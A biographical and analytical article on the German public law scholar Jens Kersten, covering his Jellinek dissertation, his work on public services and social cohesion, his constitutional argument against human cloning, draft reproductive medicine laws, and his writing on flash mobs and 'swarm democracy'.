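# Jens Kersten: Career and Work of a German Public Law Scholar

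## Education, doctorate and academic posts, from 1989 to the Munich chair

Jens Kersten, born in 1967, is a German scholar of public law, the branch of law that governs the state's institutions and their dealings with citizens. Since 2008 he has held the chair of public law and administrative sciences at Ludwig Maximilian University (LMU) in Munich. The law faculty's page on him, *Prof. Dr. jur. Jens Kersten*, still listed him in that post in 2024. Much of his work concerns the Basic Law (Grundgesetz), Germany's constitution of 1949. Its first article declares human dignity inviolable and obliges all state authority to respect and protect it.

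Readers outside public law know Kersten mainly for his choice of subjects. He wrote his second large monograph on human cloning and later wrote about intelligent machines, the crowds that form on social media, and whether nature can hold rights. *Jens Kersten*, a short profile from Duncker & Humblot, one of his publishers, lists his fields as bioethics, digital democracy, demographic change, social cohesion and the Anthropocene, the proposed name for an age in which humanity has become a geological force. A newspaper for doctors and a journal for patent attorneys reviewed the cloning book, as did the law reviews. His legal training was rather conventional, and he has also done a great deal of work on civil servants' pay, staff councils and building plans.

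### The path to a chair

Law students in Germany finish their studies with a first state examination. They then complete about two years of practical training in courts, public offices and law firms and take a second state examination, which qualifies them to work as judges or attorneys. Anyone who wants a chair also completes a doctorate and the habilitation, the qualification for a professorship, which in law requires a second large monograph. The habilitation brings the right to teach and the title of Privatdozent, but no post. The scholar has to wait for a call (Ruf) from a university, usually not the one that awarded the habilitation.

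Kersten studied in Heidelberg, Leeds and Bonn. Sources differ on when he began. The author's note in Kersten (2004), *Das Klonen von Menschen*, gives 1989, while Convoco's *Prof. Dr Jens Kersten*, a CV on the website of a foundation that organises public debates, gives 1990. 1989 is more likely, since another of his books, from 2011, repeats it. In 1993 he published an article on how far the Basic Law requires the constitutions of the German states to resemble it. He passed the first state examination in Cologne in 1994.

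In 1995 he became a research assistant at Humboldt University in Berlin. He completed his legal traineeship by passing the second state examination there in 1998, and took his doctorate in 1999. One of his articles from that year deals with the legal position of trainee lawyers.

Ulrich Battis supervised Kersten at Humboldt, and the two wrote many articles together on staff councils, civil servants' pensions and the running of universities. The law faculty accepted Kersten's habilitation thesis in the winter semester of 2003/04. In its foreword he thanks Battis for an atmosphere of "lebendigem Liberalismus" (living liberalism), and credits the second examiner, Gunnar Folke Schuppert, with encouraging him to cross into other disciplines, which he had to do to write about cell nuclei.

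Kersten soon did practical work related to his thesis. In 2005 and 2006, according to Convoco, he sat on the ethics commission of the Charité, Berlin's university hospital. His first professorship was in Dortmund, where he held the chair of spatial planning and environmental law from 2006 to 2007 in a faculty of planners rather than lawyers. He was professor of public and commercial law in Bayreuth from 2007 to 2008 and moved to Munich in 2008.

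### Georg Jellinek

Kersten wrote his doctorate on Georg Jellinek (1851–1911), who taught public law in Vienna and later in Heidelberg. Jellinek's *Allgemeine Staatslehre* (1900), a general theory of the state, became a standard work. He was known well beyond Germany. The legal scholar Winfried Brugger quotes an American obituary that counted him among the world's leading authorities on political science.

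The dissertation became a 555-page book, *Georg Jellinek und die klassische Staatslehre* (Kersten 2000). It begins with Jellinek's life, because Kersten regards it as part of the explanation. Jellinek came from a liberal Jewish family, and the authorities had executed his uncle Hermann as an agitator in 1848. The Vienna law faculty rejected Jellinek's first habilitation thesis in 1878 because it judged that he lacked legal maturity. In 1880 it refused to let him teach international law. Kersten attributes the second refusal, and the obstacles in Jellinek's Vienna career generally, to antisemitism. Jellinek resigned in 1889 and received the Heidelberg chair at the end of 1890.

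Jellinek's theory centres on a distinction between the state as a social fact, a lasting arrangement by which some people rule others, and the state as a legal person that can hold rights and duties. He wanted to keep the two views separate while using each to inform the other. According to the publisher's summary of Kersten's book, Jellinek founded the interdisciplinary dialogue in the field.

Jellinek's best-known phrase, the "normative power of the factual", concerns how the social and legal sides of the state affect each other. People tend to treat what regularly happens as what ought to happen, so a revolutionary government that breaks the old constitution can become lawful once people accept its rule. Kersten examines this idea in relation to the German revolution of 1918–19, and Jellinek's treatment of gaps in the law in relation to the Prussian budget conflict of the 1860s, when the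 government kept spending without an approved budget.

A harder problem is how law can bind the state if the state makes the law. Jellinek's answer was self-binding, in which the state first exists as a unit of power and then binds itself to its own law in the common interest. In doing so, it becomes a legal person with which citizens have a legal relationship. The Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen rejected this because he thought the state was nothing more than the legal order, so no earlier power existed that could bind itself. Kersten devotes a section to this objection, then examines what remains of self-binding in a state whose constitution already limits it.

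Six chapters of the dissertation end with a section on whether scholars today can still use the idea discussed. The European Union comes up more than once as a body that does not fit well into the inherited types of state and federation. The chapter on politics reveals the most about Kersten himself. Jellinek had held that legal scholars should not construct what is politically impossible and should presume that the highest organs of the state act lawfully. His contemporary Friedrich Tezner accused him of opportunism over this presumption, with some reason, since it favours whoever is in office. Kersten concludes that a scholar of public law cannot avoid taking a political position and should take it openly, as he does in his own later books.

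The dissertation received eleven reviews, by LMU Munich's count, in a national newspaper, in journals of political science and legal history, and in *Max Weber Studies*. Andreas Anter, who wrote the newspaper review, later edited a 2004 volume on Jellinek that included Kersten's essay "Why Georg Jellinek?".

### Four statuses and some basic concepts

In 2011 Kersten brought out a new edition of Jellinek's *System der subjektiven öffentlichen Rechte* ("system of subjective public rights"), which works out what self-binding means for the citizen (Jellinek, 2011). Subjective public rights are those that individuals hold in their dealings with the state. In his introduction, Kersten calls the book Jellinek's favourite among his own works. It first appeared in 1892, and the new edition reprints the revised text of 1905.

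Jellinek sorted the relationship between citizen and state into four statuses. The *status passivus* covers the citizen's duties, such as filing a tax return and paying the tax owed. The *status negativus* is freedom from the state, as when someone joins a choir without asking for official permission. The *status positivus* covers claims to benefits, as when parents apply for child benefit and can sue if the office wrongly refuses it. The *status activus* covers participation, such as voting in a council election.

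Kersten holds that the scheme still underlies today's theory of basic rights. That seems fair if the scheme is taken as a classification of what a right can do for its holder, but its foundation has changed. Jellinek wrote in what Kersten describes as a pre-democratic state under the rule of law, and derived rights from the state's decision to bind itself. Under the Basic Law, basic rights instead bind parliament, government and courts from the start.

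Kersten's introduction also criticizes Jellinek. In 1898 Jellinek argued that a democracy depends on today's minority being able to become tomorrow's majority, and that a minority with no such prospect needs rights of its own. Kersten considers this the central question, but remarks that Jellinek raised it in an irritatingly chauvinistic tone while opposing the official use of Czech alongside German.

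In 1885, Jellinek had also called for a constitutional court to examine disputed elections, and advised considering party strength when appointing its judges so that politicians would accept its rulings. Kersten believes that practice has proved Jellinek right, and that judges from several parties decide less by party opinion than by the constitution. For this second, broad claim, the introduction to Jellinek cites only an earlier article by Kersten himself. He has continued to work on the subject, contributing *The Normative Power of the Factual* (Kersten, 2021) to a Cambridge handbook on legal positivism.

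Every status needs a holder, called a legal subject, which is an entity that can have rights or duties of its own. Human beings, companies and towns are legal subjects and, on Jellinek's account, so is the state. Legal subjects have never needed a body or a mind. A limited company has neither, but it can own land and go to court.

Legal capacity can also be partial, meaning that an entity holds some rights or duties but not all those of a full legal person. A common German example is the unborn child, who can inherit from a father who dies before the birth if the child is later born alive. Kersten's later work on machines and swarms depends on this possibility.

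Basic rights usually give a claim to a particular person, such as a publisher who sues because the police have seized a print run. But they also have an objective side, which places duties on the state even where no individual can demand anything. In 1975 the Federal Constitutional Court derived from the right to life a duty to protect unborn life, and left open whether the unborn hold that right themselves. Kersten needed this objective side for his book on cloning, since people who do not yet exist cannot bring a claim.

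The concept is contested because every duty that judges read into a basic right leaves parliament less freedom to decide. In his dissertation, Kersten had already given two examples of matters on which a scholar has to declare a political position: this concept and the European Union.

### Administrative sciences and public services

English-language pages about Kersten often translate "administrative sciences", the second half of the Munich chair's title, as "governance", which is closer to what the field covers. Administrative lawyers traditionally asked whether an official's decision would stand up in court. In a 2021 handbook chapter, summarised by LMU Munich, Kersten describes how the field moved over thirty years towards the making of rules and decisions. This includes what an administration is for and whether it achieves its ends better by command, by contract, by supplying information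 or through competition. He regards this approach as the established state of the art, though he grants that it set off a long dispute over method.

Building law is an example of this. His chapter on it in a textbook of administrative law runs to 219 pages in the 2023 edition. Officials in this field still draw up plans and issue permits, but they also grant subsidies and negotiate contracts with investors. Their decisions determine who lives near whom, as well as who may build and how high.

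Kersten was Carson Professor in 2012–13 at the Rachel Carson Center, a Munich institute for research on environment and society, with a project on Germany's energy transition (Rachel Carson Center, *Jens Kersten*, 2012). The connection continued in his ecological writing. In 2025 he published *Rettet die Vielfalt*, a manifesto for a biodiverse society, with Katrin Böhning-Gaese and Helmuth Trischler (Torrossa bookseller listing).

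The longest-running theme in this part of his work is public services (Daseinsvorsorge), the German legal concept for the basic services and infrastructure that the state must secure. The jurist Ernst Forsthoff introduced the term in 1938, and in 2005 Kersten traced its development through Forsthoff's writings. Demographic change made providing these services a practical problem, because when people leave a region, its schools, bus lines and sewage works cost almost as much as before, but fewer residents remain to pay for them.

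Kersten's emphasis seems to have shifted on how much the state owes such places. German planning law had long aimed at equivalent living conditions across the country. In his 2006 article "Farewell to the equivalence of living conditions", he proposed a European formula, economic, social and territorial cohesion, as the new guiding idea. By 2017 he was writing, with the sociologists Claudia Neu and Berthold Vogel, that minimum standards alone are not enough, and in 2019 the three argued for equivalent living conditions as part of a politics of cohesion.

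Kersten has done most of this work with Neu and Vogel. In *Demografie und Demokratie* (2012), the three treated population ageing and decline as a conflict over distribution, between generations and between emptying villages and growing cities. In 2015 they proposed making regional public services a joint task, a constitutional arrangement in which the federal government shares duties that otherwise fall to the states.

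*Politik des Zusammenhalts* (Politics of Cohesion), which followed in 2019, contains their most general argument. Democracy depends on social cohesion, which in turn depends on public services, infrastructure and public goods. Because these need an administration to run them, a working administration is part of democratic infrastructure. The three conclude that a policy of promoting markets and competition and cutting bureaucracy endangers cohesion, and that a good administration with qualified staff is the political answer to populist division.

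The step from services to administration is convincing, but the step to populism is less so, because people who distrust the state often cite its offices as one reason. The book's answer is that democracy must win citizens over to a critical understanding of bureaucracy. This leaves open what happens where the bureaucracy is bad.

Two later books by the trio have a narrower focus. In *Das Soziale-Orte-Konzept* (2022), they looked for public places where people still meet after shops and offices have closed, and drafted proposals for supporting such places by law. *Einsamkeit und Ressentiment* (Hamburger Edition, 2024) is about loneliness and resentment, which may grow where these places disappear. In a long review, *Eine komplexe Korrelation* (2024), the sociologist Mechthild Bereswill reports that the three describe a correlation in which loneliness and resentment can strengthen each other,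 and do not claim that loneliness causes resentment. Surveys they cite show that lonely people trust public institutions less and feel less able to influence politics, and that people who feel discriminated against tend more often to look down on others.

They propose that politicians take four steps: make the problem known, win back trust through infrastructure and action against discrimination, respect a right to solitude while helping people who suffer from it, and defend democracy with the means the constitution provides. Those means range from open argument to party bans and the dismissal of disloyal civil servants. The book also discusses the ambivalent history of such dismissals in West Germany.

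Bereswill praises the book for its range and for not simplifying. The review mainly criticises how the authors move between survey findings and the philosophy of solitude from Montaigne to Arendt, often taking the connection for granted. Bereswill also finds their own resentment in their remarks on family research, where they complain that scholars prefer colourful family forms to the ordinary nuclear family.

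## Human cloning and biomedical law, 2004 onwards

In *Das Klonen von Menschen*, his habilitation thesis, published in 2004, Kersten asks whether human cloning is permissible. He concludes that cloning even a single human cell violates human dignity, physical and psychological integrity, and equality if that cell could grow into a person. He uses the term Daseinsvorsorge here for the provision that the state has to make for people who do not exist yet, whereas his later work uses it for services such as bus lines and sewage works.

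Few people wanted to defend cloning at the time. In December 2002 the Raelian sect announced the birth of a cloned baby called Eve, which caused general outrage, though the sect never produced any evidence for the claim. The constitutional lawyer Horst Dreier, who reviewed the book in the Süddeutsche Zeitung (2005), thought the outrage was much clearer than the reasons for it. Most disputes about embryos concern their destruction, but cloning a baby leads to a pregnancy and the birth of a child, so objections to it need a different basis.

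### Two techniques

Embryo splitting copies what happens when identical twins form. A laboratory divides a very early embryo into single cells or groups of cells, each of which can develop into a complete organism. Biologists call such cells totipotent. Kersten describes an experiment in which researchers split 107 rhesus monkey embryos into 368 and transferred thirteen of them, which led to four pregnancies and one live birth. In 1992 Jerry Hall and Robert Stillman in Washington split seventeen human embryos into 48. They used embryos with extra sets of chromosomes, which could not have developed far even without splitting.

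Nuclear transfer is the method that produced the sheep Dolly in 1996. Scientists remove the nucleus of an egg cell and replace it with the nucleus of a body cell, in Dolly's case from an udder. Something in the egg resets the transferred nucleus, and the egg begins to divide as if a sperm had fertilised it. The clone has the same nuclear DNA as the donor of the body cell. According to Kersten, 0.01 to 0.02 per cent of human DNA lies outside the nucleus, in the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. This DNA comes from the egg, so the clone's DNA fully matches the donor's only if one woman supplies both the egg and the nucleus.

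Either technique can serve several purposes. Reproductive cloning aims at the birth of a child. In therapeutic cloning, researchers grow the embryo in a laboratory for about four days and then take stem cells from it, for research or, in the long run, for tissue that a patient's body would not reject. Germany's national ethics council, the Nationaler Ethikrat, preferred the term research cloning because no therapy existed (*Klonen zu Fortpflanzungszwecken und Klonen zu biomedizinischen Forschungszwecken*, 2004). It cited a February 2004 report of the first stem cells from cloned human embryos. The journal retracted that report as fraudulent in 2006, and a team in Oregon obtained such cells in 2013. Kersten adds diagnostic cloning, in which a doctor separates a cell from an embryo to test it for genetic defects before implantation.

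### The gap in the Embryo Protection Act

The German Embryo Protection Act dates from 1990, six years before Dolly the sheep was born. Section 6 makes it a crime to artificially create a human embryo with the same genetic information as another embryo, a foetus, or a living or dead person. Section 8 defines an embryo as a fertilised egg capable of development, or a totipotent cell taken from an embryo.

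The provision plainly covers embryo splitting. An egg with a transplanted nucleus is a harder case, because no sperm has fertilised it, it does not come from an embryo, and its genetic information is not quite identical to the donor's. Since the Basic Law forbids courts to punish anyone beyond the wording of a criminal statute, Kersten reads the provision narrowly and concludes that it does not ban human cloning by nuclear transfer, the method that produced Dolly the sheep. He adds, with some irritation, that the legislature knew about the gap and did nothing.

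Not all other lawyers agreed. Supporters of one of the three positions in the ethics council's statement wanted to keep the ban on research cloning, so they evidently assumed that one existed. But the legislature had seen the problem with the definition. When it regulated the import and use of embryonic stem cells in 2002, it defined an embryo as any totipotent human cell, however it came about, and Germany has had two statutory definitions ever since.

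Kersten also looks for loopholes in each ban. If the law forbids identical genomes, someone can evade the ban by changing a gene in the embryo, so the law also needs a rule against such changes. He finds that no provision of the Embryo Protection Act would reliably cover this loophole. He proposes either a small amendment to three sections of the Act or a newly worded offence in a general statute on reproductive medicine.

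Kersten devotes more than 270 pages to existing bans, many of them international. A World Health Organization resolution and a UNESCO declaration, both from 1997, are not binding. A Council of Europe protocol of January 1998 binds the states that join it, but Germany had not joined. In the European Union, the Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits reproductive cloning, and a directive excludes cloning methods from patents. United Nations talks on a binding convention broke down in autumn 2003. France and Germany had started an initiative against reproductive cloning, while the United States supported a ban on all human cloning. Germany's position was awkward because the Bundestag had asked the government earlier that year to work for a ban on cloning for any purpose.

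### What is wrong with cloning a person

Most of these documents declare that cloning violates human dignity without further explanation. Dreier asks whether they mean the dignity of the clone, the original or other people involved. In Kersten's view, cloning mainly violates the dignity of the clone.

Kersten sorts cloning by purpose to apply a familiar test, going back to Kant, of whether someone is used merely as a means. A couple might clone one of themselves only because they want a child, or because they also want a bone marrow donor for the child's sick brother or sister. A laboratory might want only tissue. The test gives little reason to object to the couple who simply want a child, so it supports at best a ban that depends on motive, which is hard to prove.

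Kersten's main argument therefore uses a different test. The constitutional lawyer Günter Dürig had drawn on Kant and the experience of National Socialism to develop the "object formula", under which nobody may reduce a human being to a mere object. In its 1970 wiretapping judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court added to this formula by asking whether a treatment casts doubt on a person's standing as a subject. Kersten argues that cloning does so because other people select and assign the clone's genome, whereas nobody picks the genome of someone conceived in the ordinary way. In Dreier's summary, those people take away the clone's "Naturschicksal", a fate given by nature.

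Kersten's argument concerns how people understand themselves. He compares a person's relation to their genome with their relation to their body, and the clone has to come to terms with a genome that someone else chose. He considers it a mistake to believe that genes determine a life, and he does not rest his case on the popular images of the clone as a photocopy, a slave or a designed product.

This avoids the objection that identical twins share a genome without injury to their dignity, since nobody chose their genome for them. But when a laboratory splits an embryo, the genome still comes from the chance of conception, and twins born together would differ little from natural ones. Oddly, the argument from chance is therefore weaker against splitting, which the Embryo Protection Act clearly bans, than against nuclear transfer, which on Kersten's reading it does not ban.

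He adds three further harms. The first is physical. Animal experiments with nuclear transfer produced few births and many malformations, so trying to clone a human would endanger the physical integrity of the child and the health of the woman who carried it. This is a strong reason for a ban, but only while the technique remains unsafe. The second harm, to psychological integrity, concerns the "delayed twin", an idea he discusses with reference to the philosopher Hans Jonas. A girl cloned from her mother might take her mother's illnesses and failures as a forecast of her own, even though the forecast would be unreliable. The third harm is to equality, because other people might not accept clones as equals, despite German, European and international laws against discrimination on grounds of descent or genetic features.

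### Rights for people who do not exist

All these arguments concern someone who does not exist when the decision is made and so cannot yet hold rights. A deeper difficulty is what philosophers call the non-identity problem. If the cloned girl grew up and sued the clinic, it would be hard to say that the clinic's act had made her worse off, because she would not exist without it.

Kersten acknowledges both points. He rejects the makeshift solution of letting the girl's later rights take effect before she exists, and relies instead on the objective side of basic rights, which applies even without a claimant. From this he develops a "Verantwortungsprogramm", a programme of responsibility for future human beings. He bases it mainly on the state's duty to protect human dignity. He also considers the Basic Law's preamble, which mentions responsibility before God and humankind, its rule on the welfare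 of children, and Article 20a, under which the state protects the natural foundations of life for future generations. The method resembles the precautionary principle in environmental law, under which the state acts against a risk before anyone is harmed.

Dreier's first objection is that this step is paradoxical. Daseinsvorsorge literally means "provision for existence", but here the state provides for the clone by making sure that it never exists. The comparison with environmental law supports his objection. A state that keeps a river clean benefits people who will be born anyway, whereas a ban on cloning has no such beneficiary.

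A defender of Kersten could reply that an objective duty does not need a rights-holder, because the state would only have to prevent people from making human beings in a certain way. This is coherent, but the duty would then no longer protect the clone in any ordinary sense. That is close to the view of Dreier, who would drop the link to the rights of future individuals altogether. In his view, the ban on reproductive cloning protects the conditions under which people deal with each other in a society based on freedom and equality, and therefore everyone's dignity.

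Dreier's version avoids the puzzle about people who do not exist, but it depends on a prediction about society. A handful of clones, whose neighbours might not even know their origin, might not damage how free and equal people live together. Kersten's argument would apply even to a single clone on an island. As Dreier notes, both men arrive at a strict ban on reproductive cloning.

### One embryo, two paths

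They disagree about therapeutic cloning. Kersten holds that the ban applies from the first totipotent cell. According to Dreier, Kersten argues that every totipotent cell is a human being fully protected by the dignity guarantee. On this view, creating a cloned totipotent cell already reproduces a human being, so all cloning is reproductive and the distinction between therapeutic and reproductive cloning is only verbal.

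If a laboratory uses a man's skin cell for nuclear transfer, the egg becomes a ball of some 200 cells after a few days. If a doctor transfers it to a womb and the pregnancy succeeds, the boy who is born is the man's much younger twin. Kersten's arguments then all apply to an actual person, because the boy may be ill, may resent that others chose his genome, and may find that people treat him as a copy.

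If the laboratory takes the stem cells out on the fourth day, the embryo perishes, and nobody will ever reflect on its genome or suffer discrimination because of it. Dreier objects that he cannot see how freedom, equality and psychological integrity can sensibly apply to such a cluster of cells. He argues that the real moral problem is that the laboratory creates early embryonic life in order to destroy it, and that Kersten's approach largely hides this. That objection would apply equally to an embryo that came from an egg and a sperm, so it has little to do with cloning.

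Kersten's position has one strength. Until the fourth day the two embryos are the same, and no examination of the cells could reveal what the laboratory intends. If a cell has dignity from the start, a researcher's plans cannot take it away. But the position depends on this premise, and the arguments about the boy do not support it.

Dreier complains that Kersten avoids the debate about the status of the embryo by reducing it to the question of when the ban begins. This is a little harsh, since Kersten spends some 35 pages on the embryo's status, examining four criteria: membership of the human species, the potential to become a person, unbroken development and identity with the later adult. He also addresses the obvious objection that German criminal law protects unborn life in stages and does not even count preventing implantation, for example with a coil, as abortion. Kersten sees no contradiction,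 because abortion law responds to a special conflict in pregnancy that does not arise in a laboratory. Dreier is right, however, that Kersten gives the case against full protection before implantation much less room than the treaties.

His last objection concerns those treaties, many of which ban reproductive cloning and leave therapeutic cloning to each state. Britain, Belgium and Israel allowed therapeutic cloning at the time, while Italy, Austria and Spain prohibited it. He asks whether, if there is no difference between the two, states that allow one and ban the other contradict themselves or even break agreements they support. Kersten's reading of the Council of Europe protocol partly answers this. He finds that states may define human life as beginning with either the totipotent cell or implantation, so a state that chooses implantation does not break the protocol. By Kersten's argument,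 such a state would still fail to protect human dignity, but he cannot derive that conclusion from the international texts.

LMU Munich lists twelve reviews of the book, including Vöneky's nine-page *Die Begründung eines umfassenden Klonverbotes im Verfassungs-, Europa- und Völkerrecht* (2006), which discusses the case for a comprehensive cloning ban.

### The trouble with totipotency

Totipotency is an important criterion, but it is hard to apply. Kersten reports that researchers agree that the cells of a human embryo are totipotent up to the four-cell stage, but disagree about whether totipotency ends after eight cells or sixteen. Settling this would require cloning a human being, which he rules out. *Totipotency and Pluripotency*, a guide from DRZE, a German reference centre for bioethics, states that one can establish totipotency only after an organism has developed. The ethics council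 therefore had to infer from animals that if a procedure regularly leads to live births in many species, its human product is probably totipotent too.

The ethics council also described a workaround in which a laboratory switches off a gene that the embryo needs for implantation before the transfer. The product would never be totipotent, but it could still yield stem cells. On a strict reading of Kersten's criterion, switching off the gene would turn a violation of human dignity into ordinary laboratory work. It is hard to believe that one gene makes the moral difference between the two cases, though some people will welcome the technique as a solution.

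The criterion may also cover too much. In 2004 Kersten discussed the hypothetical conversion of a body cell directly into a totipotent one, without an egg. Since then, biologists have made mouse cells that can contribute both to an embryo and to the tissue that nourishes it, and some have called these cells totipotent. Susan Sgodda, writing in *Artifizielle menschliche Embryonen* (Heinemann, Dederer and Cantz 2022), considers the term imprecise. If a similar method produced truly totipotent human cells, Kersten's thesis would give a skin cell converted in a dish the full protection of Article 1.

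Kersten has continued to work on the question. His 2014 essay deals with the legal status of "totipotent human artefacts", and its subtitle distinguishes transient totipotency from totipotent transience. In 2016 he commented on the results of a research project on totipotency at a symposium in Hanover. His essay in the 2022 volume, on the co-evolution of the life sciences and law, concerns how the difference between constitution and statute is changing. In their preface, Heinemann and colleagues treat totipotency as a biological sign that lawyers use to decide what deserves protection. Totipotency does not explain why anything deserves protection, which requires further assumptions about what an embryo is. The same reservation applies to the 2004 thesis.

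### Draft laws

In 2011 Kersten published an essay on genetic optimisation, which his cloning book had touched on when discussing changes to the human germline. He then drafted a complete law on reproductive medicine with five other lawyers from Augsburg and Munich (Gassner, Kersten and colleagues (2013), in *Fortpflanzungsmedizingesetz*). Nine years earlier, he had wanted to place a new ban on cloning in a law of this kind.

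The draft starts from a right to use reproductive techniques. Kersten set out its structure in a 2015 talk, and the outline, *Ein modernes Fortpflanzungsmedizingesetz in Deutschland* (2015), is available from AWMF, the association of German medical societies. The draft permits in vitro fertilisation, genetic testing of embryos before implantation, sperm and egg donation, embryo transfer and surrogate motherhood. This was a considerable change, since the Embryo Protection Act makes it a crime for doctors to carry out egg donation or help with surrogacy. The draft classes sex selection, germline changes, cloning and the creation of chimeras and hybrids as abuses. It also regulates "surplus" embryos, which remain after fertility treatment. Gassner and colleagues write in the publisher's leaflet that cloning stays prohibited in principle.

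By 2015, Kersten's starting point had shifted to the person who wants a child. In 2004, the case against therapeutic cloning had depended on the status of the totipotent cell. The 2015 outline lists "fixation on the status of the embryo" among the conditions under which the German debate takes place, next to "foreign shopping", presumably patients going abroad for treatment that is illegal at home. The wording sounds like a complaint. The two positions are compatible, because one can give embryos strong protection and still think that the wishes of adults have received too little attention.

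The campaign group Gen-ethisches Netzwerk criticised the basic right to reproduce as a clever legal construct with devastating effects, because its supporters extend it from whether people have children to how they have them. It also noted that all the authors were men, which is a fair comment on a draft that regulates egg donation and surrogacy.

The legislature did not take up the draft. In 2019 the German academies of sciences were still calling for a comprehensive new law and wrote that the complexity of the matter did not justify further delay (Akademienunion, *Fortpflanzungsmedizin in Deutschland*, 2019). Müller-Terpitz, in *Fortpflanzungsmedizinrecht* (2022), counted one amendment to the Embryo Protection Act in more than 31 years. It concerned genetic testing before implantation and dated from 2011, two years before the draft. The definition that Kersten had criticised in 2004 therefore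 remained in force, alongside the broader one in the Stem Cell Act. Newer research on embryo models, structures that researchers grow from stem cells to imitate an early embryo, has made the mismatch worse. Röttger examines the legal concept of the embryo in light of these models in *Der Embryonenbegriff vor dem Hintergrund integrierter Embryomodelle* (2024).

Largely the same group later wrote two more drafts, each with eight authors. The 2015 draft concerns biobanks, collections of human tissue and data that researchers use over many years. The 2021 draft responds to a February 2020 judgment in which the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a criminal ban on organised assistance with suicide and recognised a right to a self-determined death. As its title shows, the draft combines a guarantee of that right with suicide prevention. In July 2023 the Bundestag rejected two other bills on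 assisted suicide.

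## Machines, swarms and legal status, 2010 onwards

In 2010, while still publishing on embryos and genes, Kersten began to write about crowds that gather by text message and social media. He calls them swarms, meaning collectives that form through digital networks and act without central direction. From 2015 he also wrote about machines that act on their own. In his book on cloning, he had asked whether a single cell can have dignity. With swarms and machines, the more pressing worry is usually that they cause harm and nobody is held responsible.

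### A flash mob at the checkout

In December 2007 the German service workers' union ver.di was in a dispute with retail employers. It invited its members, and anyone else who wanted to help, to leave their mobile numbers, and later texted them which shop to go to and when. On 8 December, 40 to 50 people entered a shop at Berlin's Ostbahnhof station. They blocked the tills by buying items that cost a few cents, and abandoned 40 full trolleys. The action lasted 45 to 60 minutes.

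The Federal Labour Court found this flash mob lawful in 2009. It held that the freedom the Basic Law gives to unions and employers' associations covers flash mobs as long as they are proportionate. It considered this one proportionate because the employer could order the participants out or close the shop temporarily.

Kersten criticised the ruling in May 2010 at a Munich congress on labour disputes organised by ZAAR (2010), a research centre for labour law. He set out the argument again in *Leviathan und Hive* in 2012. He writes that the damage is done by the time the employer orders anyone out, that staff cannot tell participants from ordinary customers, and that closing the shop only gives the union what it wants. He also mocks the court's remark that the employer can easily put the goods back after closing, saying the shelves would then have to fill themselves.

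A lower court had argued that the union could control the numbers by texting only some of the volunteers. Kersten replies that people forward such messages, so chance decides whether 50 or 500 turn up. But the union had a list of phone numbers and chose the time and place, so the action is a doubtful example of a crowd without a leader. His point about the employer's weak defences is stronger, and it would hold even if every participant had been a union official.

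*Neues Arbeitskampfrecht* (Kersten 2012) treats flash mobs and strikes by civil servants as signs of a new law of industrial action that endangers effective administration and social cohesion. The Federal Constitutional Court did not share Kersten's view of the Berlin case and in 2014 declined to take up the employers' complaint, so the labour court's ruling stands.

### Leviathan and hive

The 2012 article grew out of a talk on whales and swarms at the Rachel Carson Center. Its title combines two pictures of political order. In Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), frightened individuals create the state by contract, as an artificial person that holds society together by ruling it. In Bernard Mandeville's poem *The Grumbling Hive* (1705), people follow their own passions and vices and serve one another without planning to.

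Kersten treats the hive as a metaphor and warns against drawing conclusions about people from insects. He cites, for example, Karl Escherich, who used his inaugural speech as rector of Kersten's own university in November 1933 to recommend the termite state as a model for the total state. Kersten also criticizes Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri, who in *Multitude* (2004) put their hope in networked crowds that resist all sovereignty. They leave open how such a multitude would decide anything.

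In Kersten's account, a flash mob forms online and then appears in the street, seemingly from nowhere. Because people pass the call on, nobody knows whether ten or thousands will come. Participants switch within moments between acting alone and acting in parallel. Each remains free to leave, unlike the crowd members described in older mass psychology, who supposedly lost their individuality. Participants also post the event online, where anyone can see that the authorities failed to stop it.

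A human swarm, such as a flash mob, can pursue a common aim without forming anything that a court could hold responsible. Unlike a company, it has no register entry or managing director, and each participant can claim to have been shopping. Kersten notes that German law so far has rules only for swarms of bees. Four sections of the Civil Code settle who owns a swarm that has left its hive and whether its owner may chase it onto a neighbour's land. These rules do not direct the bees, and Kersten thinks lawyers should approach human swarms with similar modesty.

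Kersten applies this to public space. The Federal Constitutional Court treats a gathering as an assembly, which the Basic Law specially protects, only if its purpose can contribute to forming public opinion. Under this test, a protest arranged by phone qualifies but a mass party on a beach does not. Kersten rejects the test and adds that it is easy to evade, because the partygoers need only declare that they are protesting against it.

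His best example comes from Munich. In December 2011 a call on Facebook invited people to stand still and silent for five minutes at the Christmas market on Marienplatz. The city banned the event from 10 a.m. to 9 p.m. every day until Christmas Eve. Kersten asks how an officer could tell a silent protester from a silent visitor to the market. Assembly law also provides for a leader and advance notice, and a flash mob normally has neither. Making the person who sent the first message pay is no solution either, since even a harmless birthday invitation can spread beyond the sender's control.

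He therefore recommends relaxed coexistence, in which the state protects every kind of flash mob as an assembly and steps in only against a specific danger. But he wants flash mobs banned in labour disputes, even though he relies in both cases on the fact that nobody controls a swarm. He treats the cases differently because of who suffers. Visitors to a market can walk around people who are standing still, whereas a shop targeted in a labour dispute loses trade and has no good defence.

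Kersten calls larger and more durable networks "superorganisms", and counts search engines among them because the links and clicks of countless users help determine their rankings. In 2012 Google had over 90 per cent of the German market, and competition authorities were investigating whether it favoured its own services. Following the lawyers Jürgen Kühling and Nicolas Gauß, Kersten held that the state could rely on self-regulation for the time being. Users who noticed skewed results could switch at no cost, and he thought this threat could also prevent a dominant company from promoting its own products. It did not stop Google, which the European Commission fined 2.42 billion euros in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service. The European Court of Justice upheld the fine in 2024. However, the Commission acted under competition law, which Kersten had wanted to keep in reserve.

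He was far less relaxed about biomedicine. Helga Nowotny and Giuseppe Testa had proposed that biotechnology, bioethics and biolaw should adjust to each other continuously, without much direction from parliaments. Kersten objected that the three would then legitimize one another, so that whatever science developed would count as ethical and whatever counted as ethical would become lawful. He saw a step towards this in the commission that fills in the details of Germany's Genetic Diagnosis Act of 2009. Although the commission is formally independent, the health ministry selects its members every three years and may send representatives to all its meetings.

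### Swarms and parliament

In *Schwarmdemokratie*, Kersten (2017) extended the argument to the constitution as a whole. He remarks that a few years earlier, anyone who questioned the internet's democratic legitimacy would at best have been ignored, but anyone who now called it a democratic medium met with puzzled head-shaking. He rejects both extremes and calls the relationship between democracy and the internet ambivalent.

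Kersten argues that the state should take up the democratic potential of swarms, because otherwise it loses touch with the way society communicates. He also argues that it must protect parliament and the free mandate from attacks by swarms. Under the free mandate, set out in Article 38 of the Basic Law, members of the Bundestag represent the whole people, take no instructions and answer only to their conscience.

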